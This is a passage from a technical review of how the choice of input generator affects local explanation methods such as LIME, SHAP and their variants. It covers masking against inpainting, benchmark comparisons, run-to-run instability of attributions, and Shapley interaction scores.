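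*GLIME*, which proposes a different method from gLIME, traces LIME's instability to these small weights. If almost all of them are close to zero, LIME's penalty on complicated functions outweighs the fitting errors, so the coefficients reflect the penalty more than they reflect the model.

The LEMON paper measured the effect with two artificial models that return true inside a box or a sphere and false outside. The explained point was (1, 0, 0, …), which lies on the surface. The best linear description there uses only the first feature, so the right answer is known. LIME's coefficients were well away from that answer once the models had 10 to 20 features, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. For a box in 15 dimensions, LIME reported many features as relevant although only the first mattered. LEMON stayed close to the right answer at every number of features tested.

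This may also have contributed to LIME's failure on Communities and Crime. The tree ensemble drew records from the whole population, so LIME again relied on its weights to pick out the nearby ones, this time across 100 features. Even a generator that preserved every relationship between the columns might have produced too few records near the community being explained.

LEMON's developers compared LEMON with LIME on real data about wine, diabetes and breast cancer, using three types of model. For each explained record, they drew 50,000 new inputs from its neighbourhood and measured how far each method's linear function was from the model's output. LEMON's error was 50.8 per cent lower than LIME's on average. For a random forest on the wine data, at LIME's default neighbourhood width, the error was 0.124 for LEMON and 0.376 for LIME.

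The new test inputs came from the same distribution that LEMON samples, which gives LEMON an advantage. They were also synthetic, and at the default width those for the breast cancer data lay almost five times as far from the explained record as real records do. A linear function can match the model closely there yet describe only its behaviour on patients who could not exist. LEMON corrects the region that LIME samples, but the user would still need a learned generator to make the inputs realistic.

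A local sample can also miss the feature that decides the outcome. If a loan applicant is far from the boundary between approval and rejection, every nearby record may be approved, which leaves a regression almost no differences in outcome to fit. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for pairs of inputs just either side of the nearest part of that boundary and fits the linear model to those pairs. Across six data sets and three types of neural network, this method had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 cases.

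The methods that ABLE outperformed on local fidelity include CALIME, which generates records that follow estimated causal relations between the features. So inputs chosen for realism did not give the closest local description of the model. ABLE builds its pairs from noise and the model's outputs, without training data, and does not require them to be realistic. Its fidelity results concern functional use. *ABLE* does not test whether the explanations find a feature the model is known to rely on, since the networks were trained on ordinary data.

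The user still has to choose the width of LIME's neighbourhood. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) benchmarked LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time. With the widths it tested, LIME's scores varied a lot and its faithfulness was low. A poor LIME ranking can therefore come from the width, the generator or both, and changing only the generator won't show which.

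### Known answers from the data and from the model

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) also tested explanations against known answers. They compared five explanation methods using XAI-Bench, a collection of simulated data sets whose correct attributions follow from the distribution of the data. They found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. Adding features made the explanations worse, especially LIME's. This agrees with the box and sphere experiments. When features were highly correlated, the methods based on Shapley values did worse than MAPLE, which fits its local linear model to similar training records instead of generated ones.

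The finding about correlation has two possible causes. As correlation rises, the explanations may become less accurate, or the supposed right answers used to judge them may. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) warn in *XAI-Units* that an answer derived from the data need not be true of a model trained on those data. For example, the random forest responded to x₂ although only the correlated x₁ affected the outcome. An explanation that reports some use of x₂ is right about that forest but would count as wrong in a test based on the data. Higher correlation leaves more room for such disagreement.

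XAI-Units avoids this by pairing each simulated data set with a neural network whose weights are set by hand to give it one simple behaviour. In one network, the weight of a numerical feature depends on a category, as when salary counts differently for older and younger borrowers. In another, one feature cancels another: a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In a third, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the prediction and should get no credit.

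An explanation that fails on one of these networks has misdescribed the model, and the failure can't be attributed to training. But a known mechanism establishes only functional use, meaning which inputs the network computes with. If two of the inputs were correlated, conditional sampling would give credit to an input that the network ignores, and the test would count that as an error even for a user who wanted to measure carried information. RelShap's loan test left the same ambiguity, because its model used a column that also determined the other column.

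As a practical compromise for tree-based models, Sarpong and Commey suggest reporting attributions from independent sampling by default, and also discussing conditional attributions when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. A tester can check the independent-sampling attributions against a hand-built model, but checking the conditional ones also requires knowing the distribution of the data.

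A single run can make a random method look better or worse than it is. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, therefore run LIME or SHAP many times on the same input and count how often the selected features are exactly those in a reference set. Their score compares the odds before and after seeing the runs:

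weight of evidence = log( odds after the runs / odds before the runs )

With three features in the reference set, the score uses a prior probability of 1/2³ = 1/8, or odds of 1 to 7. If nine runs in ten select exactly those three, the odds become 9 to 1, which is 63 times higher, and the score is log 63, or about 4.1. Someone picking three features out of ten at random would hit the right three once in 120 attempts and score about −2.8, so a score of zero is better than random guessing.

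The reference set can come from an outside source, such as a known mechanism, or from the method's own average attributions. Conti and colleagues prove that when it comes from the method's own averages, the score grows without limit as the runs become more alike. A method that selects the same wrong feature every time would therefore get an excellent score for stability, and only comparison with an outside reference would reveal the mistake.

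Repeated runs of one explanation also don't measure how much the test's results vary. Alkhonini and Fkih conclude that a reliable evaluation requires several random seeds. The two COMPAS results for ordinary SHAP, 43 and 22 per cent, show how much a single round can mislead. A fair test of a generator would repeat the whole procedure, including fitting the model and training the generator.

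## Masking against generated replacements in text and images

LIME can remove features from text and images without a generator. In text, the features are words, and LIME deletes them. In images, the features are patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and LIME paints the removed ones a plain colour. It then fits its linear function to strings of ones and zeros that record which words or patches each altered copy kept.

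### What the gaps do to a classifier

LIME makes altered copies of a text by deleting words, about half of them on average, so "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad". *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on classifiers built from BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points on three data sets, while LIME's deletions lowered it by 16 to 26. Broken grammar can't explain the whole drop, because deleting words also removes information.

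The distortion from masking is easier to see in images than in text. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) ran a classifier on 100,000 copies of 200 photographs with parts greyed out. The classifier had 1,000 classes, but it labelled about a fifth of the copies as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). In one photograph of a freight car, greying out only the background cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003.

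Greying out part of an image can also leave evidence behind. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and tested whether a classifier still recognised it. The classifier was right for 92.3 per cent of the original photographs, 26.4 per cent with the bird blurred and 13.3 per cent with it greyed out, since the outline was still visible. Accuracy fell to 8.9 per cent when an inpainting model, which fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings, replaced the bird with background. Random noise looks far less natural but lowered accuracy further, to 4.4 per cent, so a realistic replacement does not always remove the most evidence.

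### The first generated replacements

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, searched for the smallest image region that preserves a classifier's prediction when an inpainting model fills in the rest. Agarwal and Nguyen then put the same inpainter, DeepFill, into LIME and called the result LIME-G. LIME-G located the main object slightly better than LIME, with an error of 26.55 per cent against 28.05 per cent.

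For text, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hid one word at a time and let BERT propose replacements. They ran the classifier on each likely candidate and weighted its output by the probability BERT gave the candidate. In terms of probabilities, the word's score is

f(x) − Σ p(w | the other words) · f(x with w in the gap)

where the sum runs over the candidates w. Kim and colleagues compare log odds instead of probabilities. This is conditional sampling with a single feature removed.

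Newer work mostly uses large language models that fill many gaps at once instead of BERT, and stronger inpainters instead of DeepFill. The early methods are still useful for showing two ways a fluent replacement can mislead.

### Restored evidence

A generator can put back the evidence that the explanation method has removed. Pham and colleagues give an example in which a classifier has to compare "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with "A group of people prepare cars for racing". The sentences contradict each other because of the balloons. If the method hides "hot", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the classifier almost always receives the original sentence.

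Let p be the probability that the generator restores the original word, and let m be the classifier's average output over all the other replacements. The word's score is then

f(x) − ( p · f(x) + (1 − p) · m ) = (1 − p) · ( f(x) − m )

Even if every other word lowered the output from 1 to 0, "hot" would score only 0.0003. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

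BERT predicted the hidden word correctly 49 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the data set. When it was correct, it gave the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. By the formula, a probability in that range makes the word's score only 14 to 19 per cent as large as it would be with a generator that never restores the word.

Pham and colleagues consider this a flaw in the method. They are right if the question is functional use, since the classifier may depend heavily on "hot". A reader interested in functional use on realistic inputs could accept the low score, because few other words fit the gap. The case resembles the two sensors that always agree, and scoring the phrase "hot air balloons" as a unit would again help. LIME hides the whole phrase only by chance. If it hides each word with probability one half, at least one of "air" and "balloons" remains in three quarters of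 the copies that lack "hot", which helps the generator restore it.

Inpainters do the same with pictures. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car.

### Added evidence

A replacement can also add evidence that was not in the original. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with "not" produces "It's also, clearly not great fun" and lowers the probability to 0.457. An explanation based on this one replacement would give the comma a score of 0.522, although the comma did little and the drop came from "not".

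Kim and colleagues' weighting largely prevents this, because BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so "not" adds about 0.001 to the comma's score. A method that uses one replacement per gap lacks this protection, and a method designed to find replacements that change the model's prediction makes the problem more likely.

A similar fault appeared in inpainting when Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and had the inpainter fill in the background. With only the bird to copy from, the inpainter put feathers and beaks into the scenery. They got more natural pictures by removing the object and keeping the background. The fault also affects Chang and colleagues' search, which keeps the important region and fills in the rest.

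### Language models inside LIME

Pham and colleagues also used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's copies. They removed the highest-ranked words from the data, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy, which should fall further if the ranking is better. LIME with BERT did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME on this test, although the test, like the retraining in the forerunner of IME, measures a new classifier instead of the original one. LIME with BERT did no better than ordinary LIME at matching the words people had marked as important.

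Tests that don't retrain the classifier can favour one way of generating inputs. Pham and colleagues compared Kim's method with deleting each word. They removed the words each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the classifier's output fell. Deletion scored better when the test deleted those words, and Kim's method scored better when the test replaced them using BERT. Kim and colleagues had used only the replacement test when they reported that their method captured importance better on this measure.

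*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write whole sentences close to the original. These sentences may use words that the original lacks, and they include examples of every class. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that a paraphrase can change grammar, vocabulary and tone at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the prediction.

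Their own method keeps LIME's masks. For each mask, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments) copies the kept words exactly and fills the gaps, producing one sentence. It makes twenty sentences for each explanation, using two strategies:

- For ten neutral sentences, the model fills the gaps so that the sentence should keep its predicted class.
- For ten boundary sentences, it fills them so that the sentence should move to another class. The method prefers to mask words already thought important, and forbids synonyms for them, so that "terrible" can become "great" but not "poor".

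The classifier then scores all twenty, and LIME's weighted regression turns the scores into attributions. The weights combine the number of shared words with a measure of similarity in meaning.

Copying the kept words solves part of the problem with paraphrases, but the regression's inputs still record only which words the language model replaced, not what it wrote instead. If the language model always succeeds, so that the classifier returns 1 for every neutral sentence and 0 for every boundary one, the choice of masks determines how the words rank, whichever words the classifier uses. Suppose the method masks "terrible" in all ten boundary sentences and in five neutral ones. The output then averages 1 when "terrible" is kept and 5/15 = 1/3 when it is masked, a difference of 2/3. A word masked in half the sentences of each kind shows no difference.

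The language model will sometimes fail to change the verdict. If a boundary sentence stays negative despite its new words, the classifier may be relying on a word that was kept. However, twenty sentences offer few such cases, and a typical film-review sentence in these tests has about twenty words to score. Generating several sentences for the same mask would show how much the output depends on the replacement, but the method allows only one sentence per mask.

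### The claimed gain of 34 to 135 per cent

Mihaila and colleagues tested 50 sentences from each of three data sets, all correctly labelled by a BERT classifier: film reviews from SST-2, hateful and offensive posts from HateXplain, and only sentences judged grammatically unacceptable from CoLA. They compared each method's scores with words marked as reasons for the label, using ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores give 0.5.

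| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Integrated gradients needs access to the network's internals. LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column, and its gains over LIME are 34, 87 and 135 per cent. The two larger gains are inflated because LIME scored well below chance. Against SHAP, which also deletes words, the gains are 29, 20 and 10 per cent.

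LIME scored only 0.255 on CoLA. Mihaila and colleagues write that broken sentences provide no signal on this dataset, but a ranking without any signal would score about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than any method in the table. One possible cause of the low results is that the comparison used LIME's scores for the wrong class. That would fit its result of 0.510 on SST-2, where half the sentences were positive and half negative, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

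The table also gives little support to the idea that fluent text matters most. SHAP, which uses deletions, beat LLiMe, which uses fluent sentences, on all three data sets. The comparison on HateXplain is weak, since LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86 per cent of the posts, probably because safety filters blocked the language model. But on SST-2, LLiMe produced an explanation for every sentence and still scored below chance.

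On a second measure, which puts more weight on precision among the top-ranked words, SHAP beat LIME-LLM on SST-2 by 0.455 to 0.425. Replacing Claude with Gemini 3 Flash lowered LIME-LLM's ROC-AUC on CoLA to 0.544, the same as SHAP's.

LIME-LLM explained the 150 sentences with 150 calls to the language model in 58 minutes, while LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours.

### Whether human-marked words are the right answer

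The marks come from different procedures. Three people marked each HateXplain post, with only moderate agreement. For SST-2 and CoLA, the main text of *LIME-LLM* describes two people labelling the test sentences independently, but its appendix describes two people checking words that a language model had marked. If the appendix is right, one version of Claude proposed the marks and another generated the inputs for the method that ranked first.

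Even perfect annotations would only show why a person would choose the label. A classifier may label a review positive because it contains the name of a popular director. An explanation that ranks the name first is then correct about the classifier, but it counts as wrong if the annotators marked "moving" and "funny". Testing only correctly classified sentences doesn't prevent this, because a classifier can reach the right label through a shortcut such as the director's name.

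In their annotation work, Mihaila and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the important words directly, without access to the classifier. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its marks were right with how many of the right words it found, was 0.66 on SST-2 and 0.88 on CoLA. A language model can therefore match human marks fairly well without any information about the model being explained. The same ability could affect the replacements that LIME-LLM's language model generates.

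Researchers call an explanation plausible if it matches human reasons, and faithful if it matches how the model works. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to four sizes of one language model. Larger models performed better, but their explanations were no more plausible. They suggest that LIME's explanations become less faithful as models grow. The same result would occur if LIME were faithful and larger models relied on words that people don't mark as reasons.

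LIME-LLM's results are therefore evidence that its explanations are plausible. To test whether they show what the classifier uses, one could train a classifier to depend on a planted word and check whether the method finds it. One could also randomise the classifier's weights, as Pham and colleagues did. If the explanations still matched the human marks after randomisation, they could not be describing the classifier.

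### Inpainting in LIME

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) present LILI, a version of LIME for images that fills removed patches using a newer inpainter, LaMa, and leaves the rest of LIME almost unchanged. They compared 10,000 photographs with five altered copies of each, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features computed by a neural network. Lower is better, and LILI scored 6.7, LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5.

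By this measure, LIME-G's pictures were further from real photographs than LIME's plain patches, although Agarwal and Nguyen had found them more plausible. Lindl and colleagues used a different implementation of DeepFill, which may explain some of the gap. The measure also can't detect restored evidence, since an inpainter that put every removed object back exactly would get a distance of zero.

Lindl and colleagues removed patches covering three rose hips in a photograph, but a few coloured pixels remained around the edges of the fruit, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from them. Their remedy is to enlarge each removed patch by a few pixels on every side. With eight extra pixels, LaMa filled the area with background, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

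To judge the explanations, they cropped each picture to the region ranked as important, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The saliency score is

log( max(a, 0.05) ) − log( p )

where a is the crop's share of the picture and p is the probability the classifier gives the original class. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low score, which is better. The table gives averages over 100 pictures.

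| Extra pixels | LILI | LIME-G | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.766 | −1.637 | −1.625 |
| 3 | −1.816 | −1.699 | – |
| 5 | −1.733 | −1.647 | – |
| 8 | −1.692 | −1.744 | – |

LILI did best when its patches were enlarged by three pixels. Its lead over LIME was then 0.19, equivalent to a crop about 17 per cent smaller at the same confidence. Enlarging the patches accounts for only 0.05 of that lead. These differences are small compared with the variation between pictures, as the middle half of the scores span more than a full point. Enlarging the patches by eight pixels removed the rose hips but gave LILI its worst average score, perhaps because larger patches also cover parts of their neighbours. LIME-G did best with eight pixels, so a user can't assume that the best setting for one inpainter will suit another.

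Unlike human marks, the saliency score depends on what the classifier does. But it tests only whether a crop is enough for the prediction, and the classifier may also have used something outside the crop.

LILI's rankings were slightly less stable than LIME's. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between rankings over ten runs per picture averaged 0.852 for LILI, 0.889 for LIME and 0.723 for LIME-G. Lindl and colleagues point out that LIME always paints a given patch the same colour, whereas an inpainter's replacement depends on which other patches are missing. Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more consistent than LIME, but they used a different classifier and different measures of agreement. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.4 for LIME and 8.7 for LIME-G.

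*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes leaving the gaps unfilled and correcting the classifier's output. The method needs only the classifier's probability for each class. It adds no content to the input, so it can't restore the removed evidence or introduce a misleading word. But a correction that uses only those probabilities must treat two altered pictures alike if the classifier gives them the same output, even when only one still shows a bird's outline.

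## How the generator changes rankings and interaction scores

For most trained models, nobody knows which features the model relies on. Researchers can still keep the model fixed, change the generator and measure how much the attributions change. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) does this for a model of house prices.

### Seven ways to fill in a house

Researchers trained a random forest on house sales in King County, Washington, from January 2020 to October 2023, and used it to predict prices for houses sold in December 2023. Half of the predictions were within about 11 per cent of the sale price. To explain the predictions, they calculated Shapley values using seven ways of supplying values for the removed features.

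The methods measure a house against different averages, so their raw attributions are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues therefore took 500 random pairs of houses and divided the difference in floor area's attribution by the difference in floor area, which gives a price per square foot.

| Source of the removed features | Average price per square foot |
|---|---|
| Zeros | $95 |
| One typical value per feature | $149 |
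| TreeSHAP, using the share of training records on each branch | $158 |
| Uniform draws | $170 |
| 100 training records, independent sampling | $172 |
| Conditional sampling | $234 |
| Ten k-means centres | $260 |

The choice of generator also changed which feature ranked as most important across the test houses. Construction grade ranked first with independent sampling from training records, while floor area ranked first with either conditional sampling or k-means centres.

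For one 1,360-square-foot house with a grade of 6, independent sampling attributed −$97,000 to floor area and −$183,000 to grade. Conditional sampling attributed −$316,000 to floor area. Part of the difference probably comes from what floor area indicates about other features, since small houses tend to have fewer rooms and plainer fittings.

The table also shows that results from independent sampling depend on the background set. Using the k-means centres instead of the 100 training records changes the result by $88 per square foot, while switching from independent sampling with those records to conditional sampling changes it by only $62. A user who reports "independent sampling" without describing the background set therefore omits a choice that can matter more than the sampling rule.

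The values in the "uniform" row may not have been uniform, because the software drew on 100 training records. That would explain why the result is so close to $172. Some of the conditional generator's difference from the other methods may be estimation error, because it also learned from only 100 training records and used only 100 sets of kept features.

Xu and colleagues recommend an eighth option, Baseline Shapley with another real house as the baseline, which takes the values of all removed features from that house. In their example, the explained house is 430 square feet smaller than a comparable one, and this lowers its predicted price by $27,000. An estate agent could check that statement, whereas the −$97,000 above refers to no particular house.

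They argue that using a similar house as the reference keeps the mixed inputs plausible. Their price-per-square-foot result doesn't test this, because it was about $189 with similar houses and $191 with randomly chosen ones. In another test, they changed only the floor area of a house. Their method had to attribute the whole change in price to floor area, because it always gives zero to features that are equal in both houses. Conditional sampling spread the change over several features.

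Statistical tests confirmed that the seven methods gave different distributions of prices per square foot. But Xu and colleagues don't report results from rerunning the same method with another 100 training records, so we can't tell how much of each difference is due to chance.

### Running the same explanation again

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP's explanations differ by chance when someone repeats the same procedure on the same input. They call this "explanation multiplicity". Their four data sets covered 988 German loan applicants, 392 patients with or without diabetes, the incomes of about 46,000 people, and 45,000 borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit data set. They ran Kernel SHAP five times on each test input, with a new background set of 100 training records each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare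 per input.

The table shows the results for one trained neural network, an FT-Transformer, which is a design for tabular data.

| Data set | Pairs of runs with different top-three features | Pairs of runs with a different first feature | Inputs on which the five runs disagreed about the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

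One German applicant had a predicted 94 per cent chance of being a bad risk. No two of the five runs gave this applicant the same top three features. The attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Still, a rejected applicant could receive quite different reasons depending on which run the lender kept.

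On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions sometimes had less stable feature rankings than uncertain ones. Only 6.7 per cent of the borrowers in this dataset fell seriously behind on their payments, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that many attributions are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them. They did not test this cause separately.

### Background set, kept sets and training

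The background set, the sample of kept sets that Kernel SHAP evaluates, and the model itself, if someone retrains it, can all vary between runs. To study retraining, Hwang and colleagues changed the random seed used in training and kept the explanation settings fixed. On the two small data sets, retraining usually changed the explanations more than redrawing the background set did. On the two large ones, repeating the explanation of a single trained model changed them more than retraining did.

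The effect of the background set is harder to separate from that of the kept sets, because the software's random seed did not fully control which kept sets Kernel SHAP used. For diabetes, the income data and Give Me Some Credit, however, Kernel SHAP evaluated every kept set, since these datasets have at most ten features and therefore at most 1,024 kept sets. The 42.9 per cent in the table therefore reflects the choice of background records.

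German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 possible kept sets, of which Kernel SHAP used 1,024. Using all 790 training records as the background set stopped the background from varying, but the top three features still differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the two neural networks tested. This suggests that sampling the kept sets caused the remaining differences. On the diabetes data, neither the background nor the kept sets varied when the full background set was used, and the share of pairs that differed fell to roughly zero.

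A larger background set reduces the problem slowly. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the set from 100 to 1,600 records lowered the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49 to 19 per cent. This takes considerable computing time, since explaining the 9,000 test borrowers once took about 24 hours on a graphics processor even with 100 records.

K-means centres reduce variation between runs with less computation, but they also change the value function, so they can consistently give a different explanation from the full training data. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, using an explanation based on all the training records as the reference. The top three features differed from the reference in 89 per cent of comparisons with 100 k-means centres, against 6 per cent with 100 random records. This makes it more likely that the $88 gap in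 the house-price study was a real effect of the centres rather than chance.

They also repeated a conditional explanation on the diabetes data, using conditional inference trees as the generator. The first feature differed in 5.2 per cent of pairs for one network and 5.8 per cent for another, compared with 7.1 and 9.0 per cent under independent sampling. These lower rates don't show that conditional sampling is more reliable, because the trees learned from the same 313 patients every time, whereas independent sampling drew a new set of 100. If the trees learned the wrong relationships between features from those 313 patients, all five runs would share the mistake.

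### Small changes in score and a new first place

The instability is easy to miss with the usual measure, which is the distance between two lists of attributions: the square root of the summed squared differences. Hwang and colleagues compared each distance with what one would expect if the attributions were split at random in a broadly similar pattern:

expected squared distance = ( 2T² / (κ + 1) ) · ( 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(n − r) )

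Here T is the total size of the attributions, set at 0.4, and n is the number of features. The r leading features receive a share ρ of the total on average, and κ controls how close the random splits stay to that average. With ten features and the settings that give the lowest threshold in the study, the square root is about 0.125. Almost no two runs on any data set were that far apart, even on Give Me Some Credit, where the feature ranked first often changed.

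Two features with attributions of 0.05 and 0.04 swap ranks if the first falls and the second rises by slightly more than 0.005 each. This moves the explanation a distance of about 0.007, one eighteenth of the threshold. Shifts of this size are ordinary on Give Me Some Credit, where explanations from 100 random records were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation that used all the training records.

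A large distance can also leave the ranking unchanged. If the leading attribution falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the next one stays at 0.05, the distance is 0.15 but the order is the same. So average score differences can't show whether a generator matters to someone who reads only the top of the list. This limitation applies to the average SHAP changes that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja called almost negligible on ordinary classifiers.

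### A noise floor for comparing generators

Rank correlation looks like a better measure because it uses only the order of the features. It equals 1 for identical rankings, and for n features without ties it is

1 − 6 · Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the number of places each feature moves. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured it for repeated explanations of a random forest that predicts from 12 features whether someone earns more than $50,000. Across 120 people, the median correlation between two runs on the same input was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP.

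With 12 features, a correlation of 0.944 means that the squared changes in rank add up to 16. That would happen if the features in each of two pairs, ranked two places apart, swapped places. Swapping two neighbours anywhere in the ranking gives 0.993, so the top feature can change even when the correlation is very high. Here, most of the movement was lower in the ranking, since the median pair of runs had the same top three features.

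Kernel SHAP's 0.997 is less reassuring than it looks because it probably leaves out the effect of redrawing the background set. Patel used a background set of 40 records and attributes the random variation to sampling 1,500 of the 4,096 kept sets. On Give Me Some Credit, redrawing the background set alone changed the first feature in 42.9 per cent of pairs.

Patel wanted to test a change in the input, not a new generator. He replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the forest received it, and tried six sets of bands. The attribution of age changed with every set. The median change exceeded the variation between repeated runs with all six sets for Kernel SHAP, but with only two for LIME, both of which divided ages into just three bands.

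The runs with and without age bands shared the same random draws, so the smaller LIME effects could still be real. But someone comparing just one ordinary LIME run before the change with one after it could not have told those smaller effects from noise, and all six effects would have looked like findings.

Measuring a generator's effect on rankings also requires comparing repeated runs with the same generator. Suppose two features have equal attributions under each of two generators, so random error decides which ranks first in each run. Two runs will then rank different features first half the time, whether they use the same generator or different ones. A researcher who compared only runs with different generators would wrongly conclude that the generator changes half the rankings, although random error caused all the differences.

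If switching generators on Give Me Some Credit changed the top feature for 40 per cent of borrowers, that would be no more change than Hwang and colleagues found by repeating the same explanation. The researcher needs several runs with each generator to compare the disagreement between generators with the disagreement within each one. Averaging the runs first makes the test more sensitive, since averaging ten runs reduces independent random errors to about a third. If a difference remains, the two generators have different value functions for this model. Repeated runs can't show which generator better matches what the model relies on.

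### What clear explanations leave out

When the correct answer is unknown, researchers can instead ask the people who use explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the study in which analysts preferred independent draws for each feature, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases concerned card fraud, loans, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and a few automatically generated sentences about them. They decided whether the case was risky, stated their confidence and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

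*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 represents the average over all the explanations in the clarity results, and the result with no explanation in the confidence and accuracy results. The table shows five of the eight variants.

| Source of the removed features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Uniform draws | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
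| Independent sampling, all values from one record | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Independent sampling, each value drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional sampling | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1.52 would raise a 50 per cent share of clear explanations to about 60 per cent. The clarity gains in the third and fifth rows were small enough to be due to chance. Conditional sampling made participants more confident, but no variant reliably improved their decisions.

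How clear participants found an explanation shows little about what the model relies on, because they could not look inside the model. For the two sensors that always agree, a chart that gives all the credit to one sensor may be easier to read than a chart that splits it equally, but it would be just as easy to read if it named the wrong sensor. Decision accuracy doesn't establish what the model relies on either, because it depends on whether the case was really risky. An analyst could read a perfect account of why the model made a mistake and still agree with the mistake.

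The explanations that participants rated were approximations. To produce them quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions that each variant would give. On average over the data sets and models, the network's top feature matched Kernel SHAP's for 80 per cent of inputs when all the removed values came from one record, but for only 63 per cent under conditional sampling. The lowest figure was 53 per cent, for a variant that takes removed values from an altered record with a different outcome. These last two variants also raised confidence most, so people can evidently feel surer of a decision even when the explanation's top feature often differs from the one Kernel SHAP would rank first for the same variant.

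### The Shapley interaction index

A ranking of single features can't show whether two features work together. A house's latitude and longitude, for example, identify its location only in combination. Muschalik and colleagues describe how to measure such joint effects with the same value function that SHAP uses. For features i and j and a set S that contains neither, the joint effect is

Δ(S) = v(S with i and j added) − v(S with i added) − v(S with j added) + v(S)

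It is the change from adding both features, less the changes from adding each one alone. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of these effects over all such sets:

I(i, j) = Σ Δ(S) / ( (n − 1) · C(n − 2, |S|) )

The weights have a similar meaning to those in the Shapley value. If features join in random order, with i and j joining together as a single unit, the weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S have joined before them. Muschalik and colleagues interpret a positive score as synergy, a negative score as redundancy, and a score of zero as independent effects that add up.

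With only two features, S can only be the empty set and the formula reduces to

I = v(both) − v(x₁) − v(x₂) + v(none)

### The sensors that always agree

The two sensors show how much this number depends on the generator. As before, the model returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and would return a at (1, 0) and b at (0, 1), which never occur. At (1, 1), independent sampling gives

I = 1 − (a + 1)/2 − (b + 1)/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 − (a + b)/2

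Under conditional sampling, either sensor alone already fixes the output at 1, so

I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2

| Model | a | b | Interaction score, independent sampling | Interaction score, conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns 1 only if both are 1 (AND) | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| returns x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| returns 1 if either is 1 (OR) | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

All three models agree on every record, but independent sampling gives scores that indicate synergy in the first, no interaction in the second and redundancy in the third. Each score correctly describes its model's formula. An engineer who wants to know what happens if one sensor fails needs these scores, because the AND model would then miss a reading of 1 and the OR model would not. Someone explaining the machine's normal operation does not need them.

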